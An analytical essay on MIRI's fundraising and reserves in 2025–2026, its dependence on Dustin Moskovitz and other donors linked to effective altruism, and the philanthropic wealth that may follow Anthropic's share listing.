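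Including SFF's money, the fundraiser brought in $3,402,437, or 56.7% of the target. MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437, which is the sum of the donations and SFF's exact $1,607,000. The $7,000 difference seems to come from rounding SFF's amount in the first figure.

The 56.7% figure overstates how well other donors responded, because it includes all of SFF's money. Those donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for.

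About 350 donors contributed, which makes the average gift about $5,150, though a typical gift was probably much smaller. Around 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The donors fall into two groups:

| | Donors | Share of the money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had given before | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |

(MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person, so the real number of donors is a little higher and the averages a little lower.)

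More than half the donors were new, which is encouraging for an organisation that wants to reach new people. The book may have drawn them, but MIRI has not published figures on why they gave. Most of the money still came from previous donors. Some of them presumably first gave to fund mathematics, so their gifts are some evidence that the change of strategy did not drive away all of MIRI's old supporters.

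MIRI called this its most successful fundraiser ever. It suggested that low cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced donations, because cryptocurrency owners tend to donate more when prices are high. That is plausible, given how much of MIRI's money came from them in 2021.

Even so, at $8 million a year, the donors' $1.8 million would pay for less than three months of MIRI's work, or about five months with the match. MIRI would have to raise more than twice that total every year to cover its spending with fundraisers like this one.

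### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for more money. Then in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, this came to $16.3 million:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
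| Individual donors in the fundraiser | $1.8M | 11% |
| SFF | $1.6M | 10% |

Two donors gave 79% of the money, and Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as all the fundraiser's donors combined. Nobody outside MIRI can say whether the anonymous donors of 2021 and 2026 are the same.

Adding $16.3 million to the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left gives about $26 million. That would last 3.3 years if MIRI spent $8 million a year, or 2.6 years at $10 million. MIRI wrote that the new money had "roughly tripled" its reserves, but by these figures the reserves grew about 2.6 times, so MIRI rounded up or had a little less than $10 million to begin with.

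The fundraiser and the $2.9 million gift were enough to bring MIRI's reserves to about $16 million, its two-year target, without Moskovitz's money. His $10 million gave MIRI room to hire and run larger campaigns.

MIRI's reserves will shrink quickly if it uses that room. Leaving aside investment returns and smaller gifts, it would end 2026 with about $18 million if it spent $8 million during the year, enough for a little more than two years at that rate. If it spent $10 million and planned to continue at that rate, it would have about $16 million, $4 million less than its two-year rule requires.

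As of early December 2026, MIRI had not announced another fundraiser or large gift, although public alarm about AI had peaked that autumn. MIRI's 2026 tax return, which should show how fast it is spending the new money, is due in May 2027.

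## Is MIRI independent of effective altruism?

Moskovitz supplied most of the money MIRI raised around the start of 2026, and his fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. It is easy to conclude that effective altruism now pays for MIRI. MIRI's defenders can reply that it changed course without a new grant from the movement's largest funder, and that hundreds of individuals gave to its fundraiser. Both sides have their facts right, but independence can mean at least three things:

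- **Strategy:** Does MIRI choose its own aims?
- **Approval:** Does an effective altruist organisation have to approve its grants?
- **Money:** Would MIRI survive if donors with ties to effective altruism left?

MIRI chooses its own aims and probably doesn't need approval from any effective altruist organisation, though its largest recent gift is hard to classify as effective altruist or not. It could operate without effective altruist donors for several years, but not permanently at its present size.

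### Who decides what MIRI does

The order of events is the best evidence that MIRI sets its own strategy. Open Philanthropy announced its last grant to MIRI in 2020, when MIRI was still a research institute. MIRI put policy first in January 2024, and Moskovitz gave his $10 million about two years later, so his gift can't have caused the change.

Effective altruism's older money arguably helped pay for MIRI's turn to advocacy. MIRI lived on its reserves from 2022 to 2024, and those reserves lasted partly because Open Philanthropy had covered earlier costs. MIRI had $15.2 million at the end of 2024. Without Open Philanthropy's $14.6 million, the same spending would have left it with about $600,000, although it would have spent less or looked for other donors. Open Philanthropy therefore helped give MIRI the freedom to change direction, though it had no say in which direction MIRI chose.

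Donors can also influence an organisation without giving it orders. If MIRI hopes for another $10 million from Moskovitz, it may avoid saying things he would dislike. There is little sign of this so far, though outsiders wouldn't see any criticism MIRI decided not to publish. Months after his gift, MIRI's president was due to speak at a march on Anthropic, a company Moskovitz helped to start, and MIRI's November campaign accused the AI companies of breaking their safety promises. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, speaking for himself, also criticised Open Philanthropy in 2026.

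### Who approved the $10 million

MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name but did not say whether he gave the money personally, through his foundation Good Ventures, or on Coefficient Giving's advice. It also gave no reason for the gift, and Moskovitz does not appear to have explained it publicly.

The route matters because a gift through Good Ventures would probably have involved Coefficient Giving's staff. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, work closely with Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. But the couple could have overruled Coefficient Giving's staff, since they hold two of the three seats on Good Ventures' board, according to the foundation's *Governance* page.

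Moskovitz's comments suggest he may well have made the decision himself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had deferred to others for a long time, until it became too much, and added, "I do want agency over our grants". He also asked readers not to confuse his opinions with those of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom disagreed with him.

In an October 2025 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Moskovitz said that while he ran Asana, a software company, he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to pursue the argument. He stepped down as chief executive that year, partly to concentrate on AI, so he had more time to form his own view by the time he gave to MIRI. This is only circumstantial evidence that the gift was his own idea, and it would also fit a gift that Coefficient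 Giving's staff suggested and he liked.

If the money came from the Good Ventures Foundation, the foundation's tax return for 2026 should list it, because American private foundations must name their grant recipients. But other entities associated with Good Ventures also make grants, so a missing entry would not prove that Moskovitz gave the money personally.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched the 2025 donations, is separate from Coefficient Giving. MIRI needed Tallinn's approval for that grant more than it needed the effective altruism movement's.

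### How the donors describe the movement

Moskovitz told Stratechery that "there is no EA org", and compared talk of funding effective altruism to talk of funding Antifa, a loose network of left-wing activists. He said he funds particular organisations to do particular things. In March 2025 he told the forum writer Ozzie Gooen (*Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*) that effective altruists share the question of how to do the most good but not an answer to it. He added that the community was "often specifically alien to me and my values".

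The New York Times places him much closer to effective altruism, calling him "deeply involved" in it and the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Jacobine (2026) quotes the article at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

Moskovitz is right that effective altruism has no headquarters that could give MIRI instructions. But he is the movement's main source of money, so his preferences affect it far more than almost anyone else's, however little he feels at home in it.

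Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is surprising given what he has said about the people who run it. MIRI grew up with the rationality community, whose norms he has objected to on the forum. In the October interview, a few months before the gift, he described effective altruists who want to pause AI as a particular subgroup and said he had not signed their letter. He also mentioned the "very confident statements" of Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and did not mean it as praise.

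He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought MIRI was useful despite disagreeing with parts of its message. Either way, MIRI did not have to moderate that message to get the money, which supports its claim to choose its own strategy.

In his forum comments, Moskovitz explained why he no longer wanted to fund some unconventional causes. He had less conviction about insect welfare, for example, than about the welfare of chickens, cows and pigs, and preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over. He had also decided that he was responsible for what grantees did with his money. So even if MIRI's campaigns were working, it could lose his support because he had grown uncomfortable with it.

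Tallinn does not seem to have described his relation to effective altruism in similar detail, though he has said more about why he invests in AI companies.

### Investing in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz became a non-voting observer on its board. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). By then he thought the plan had failed, because people were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public.

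When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Moskovitz said he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He wanted Anthropic and every other leading developer to slow down. According to their spokesman, the couple had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit from selling it. The stake is now worth billions. The spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

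If governments agreed to a halt, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value. By funding MIRI, Moskovitz is therefore working against his own charity's financial interest, and Tallinn against his own if he has kept his shares. That is some evidence that they are sincere, and their investments don't show that either man secretly wants MIRI to fail. But $10 million is less than 1% of a stake worth billions, and a person could spend that much as insurance while still hoping the company does well.

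Moskovitz's gift also doesn't show that Anthropic's success is paying for MIRI. When he made it, Anthropic was still a private company, and the unnamed nonprofit already owned his stake. Unless that nonprofit made the gift, the money probably came from the rest of his fortune, which he made mainly as a co-founder of Facebook.

The investments do show that both men once bet that it was worth helping careful people build advanced AI, because others would build it anyway. MIRI would reject that bet. Alexander defends a similar one in Plan C.

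Tallinn has accepted part of the criticism. In an online comment, he denied that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he conceded that the critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, an account of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares developed. Roughly, under this theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Anthropic could easily have replaced one worried investor but might have struggled to replace all of them. Tallinn added that Moskovitz's policy had been much like his own.

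### What effective altruists asked MIRI

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) promised to "try a range of experiments" to alert people to the danger. When it posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets for the past several years. The reader suggested that if some of the research was too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours it had taken and whether it was still going on.

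The questioner also asked about MIRI's judgement, including which projects had been big successes and how MIRI could tell, which failures had still been reasonable bets, and what any of these projects showed about the team's ability to carry out its next ones. The questioner pointed out that other groups whose plans change often, such as the research organisation Rethink Priorities, still have to answer questions like these to get money from donors who care about effectiveness.

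The harshest critic in the thread noted that the $6–10 million MIRI wanted could otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farm animals or to other AI safety groups. This critic thought donors should examine MIRI especially closely because Yudkowsky had accepted that his policy might increase the risk of war.

A MIRI employee replied that donors who want to buy a specific result should probably give MIRI less. MIRI was looking for people who would fund many unusual attempts, knowing that most would fail and a few might succeed spectacularly. It wanted the freedom to try things it could not fully justify in advance. It had posted on the forum mainly for the few readers who liked this approach, and because the two communities share so much history.

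When pressed for examples, the employee gave the personal opinion that both agent foundations and the book were a "slam dunk", and that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought that people at MIRI were fairly well calibrated about their projects, meaning that projects they give a 20% chance of working succeed about 20% of the time.

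MIRI is right that donors who insist on proof beforehand will rarely pay for anything new. Even Coefficient Giving, which is known for careful research, accepts this. Tuna told Stanford PACS that in risky philanthropy "you're constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet".

But the readers were right to expect a better account afterwards. Tuna gave one for her decision, which she regrets, to wait for more data on lead poisoning after her staff first identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019. MIRI could likewise write down each project's chance of success before starting and publish the results later. This would take almost no effort and let donors check the claim about calibration. MIRI would also have to define success in advance. Agent foundations is a success if the aim was to influence how other researchers think about agency, but MIRI judged in 2024 that the whole field,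 including its own work, had made little progress on alignment.

Because of Moskovitz's gift, MIRI no longer urgently needed to satisfy these readers. It now depends less on effective altruists' standards of evidence and more on one man with close ties to their movement. I don't think that is an improvement, because the readers asked good questions.

### Could MIRI do without these donors?

A donor who leaves can't take back what MIRI already has. Counting the large gifts, MIRI had about $26.3 million for 2026 and later years. Suppose it spends $8 million a year, raises $1.8 million a year from individuals, as it did in December 2025, and gets nothing from anyone else. Its money would last

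$26.3 million ÷ ($8 million − $1.8 million) ≈ 4.2 years,

or until early 2030. If it spends $10 million a year, the money lasts about a year less. MIRI thinks superintelligence could arrive before then, so for its purposes this is a long time. Even without Moskovitz's gift, it would have started with about two years of spending in hand.

After the reserves ran out, MIRI would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its size or find other rich donors. The estimate also assumes that the individual donors keep giving. Some of them are probably effective altruists, since MIRI advertised the fundraiser on the movement's forum, but nobody has published how many. The anonymous donor who gave $2.9 million in January could be one too.

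Critics are right that MIRI can't keep up its present work on small donations, and that the two rich backers whose names are public both invested early in Anthropic. But, as MIRI's defenders say, neither man could quickly stop it.

### The money from Anthropic and OpenAI

MIRI may soon have many more wealthy potential donors. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, Smith reports. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that if the owners spent 10% of this each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion annually, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. MIRI's budget of $8 million is one five-thousandth of that $40 billion.

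Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. At the offer price, its employees' options and other equity were worth nearly $250 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees now have more than $100 million each.

Much of this wealth may go to charity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reports that employees have committed shares as well. But Fortune's article on the founders' pledge (2026) mentions critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have yet to follow through. The shares are also volatile. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*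 (2026).

Some of these people might pay for a halt. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, so the people with the most valuable shares may have known MIRI's arguments for years. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters against having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

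Most shareholders probably won't, though. Employees who thought the project was wrong had good reason to leave, and those who stayed are more likely to accept Anthropic's argument that a careful company can push its rivals to be safer. A halt would also reduce the value of any shares they still hold, including those they plan to give away. Once they have sold the shares, they no longer have that reason to oppose a halt, but they may still have friends and colleagues at the company. They might prefer Moskovitz's position, that everyone should slow down, to MIRI's.

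The organisations that will help them give don't seem especially likely to choose MIRI either. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says he has basically no idea how much money to expect, because the donors are a lot of individuals. Coefficient Giving recently gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds things like bed nets and vaccinations, so a large share of any new money could go to causes unrelated to AI.

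Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The fund could not use its equity for lobbying or political giving, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* (2026). Much of MIRI's work is public education, which that rule might allow, but a fund created by Anthropic is unlikely to pay for advertisements warning that Anthropic may kill everyone.

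MIRI needs only a few exceptions among those 600 early employees. If six of them each gave it about $1.3 million a year, they would cover almost its whole budget. MIRI would then depend on people who got rich from a company it wants to stop, and some of them would probably be effective altruists. If they gave anonymously, as MIRI's largest donor has done since 2017, nobody outside MIRI could tell how independent it was.
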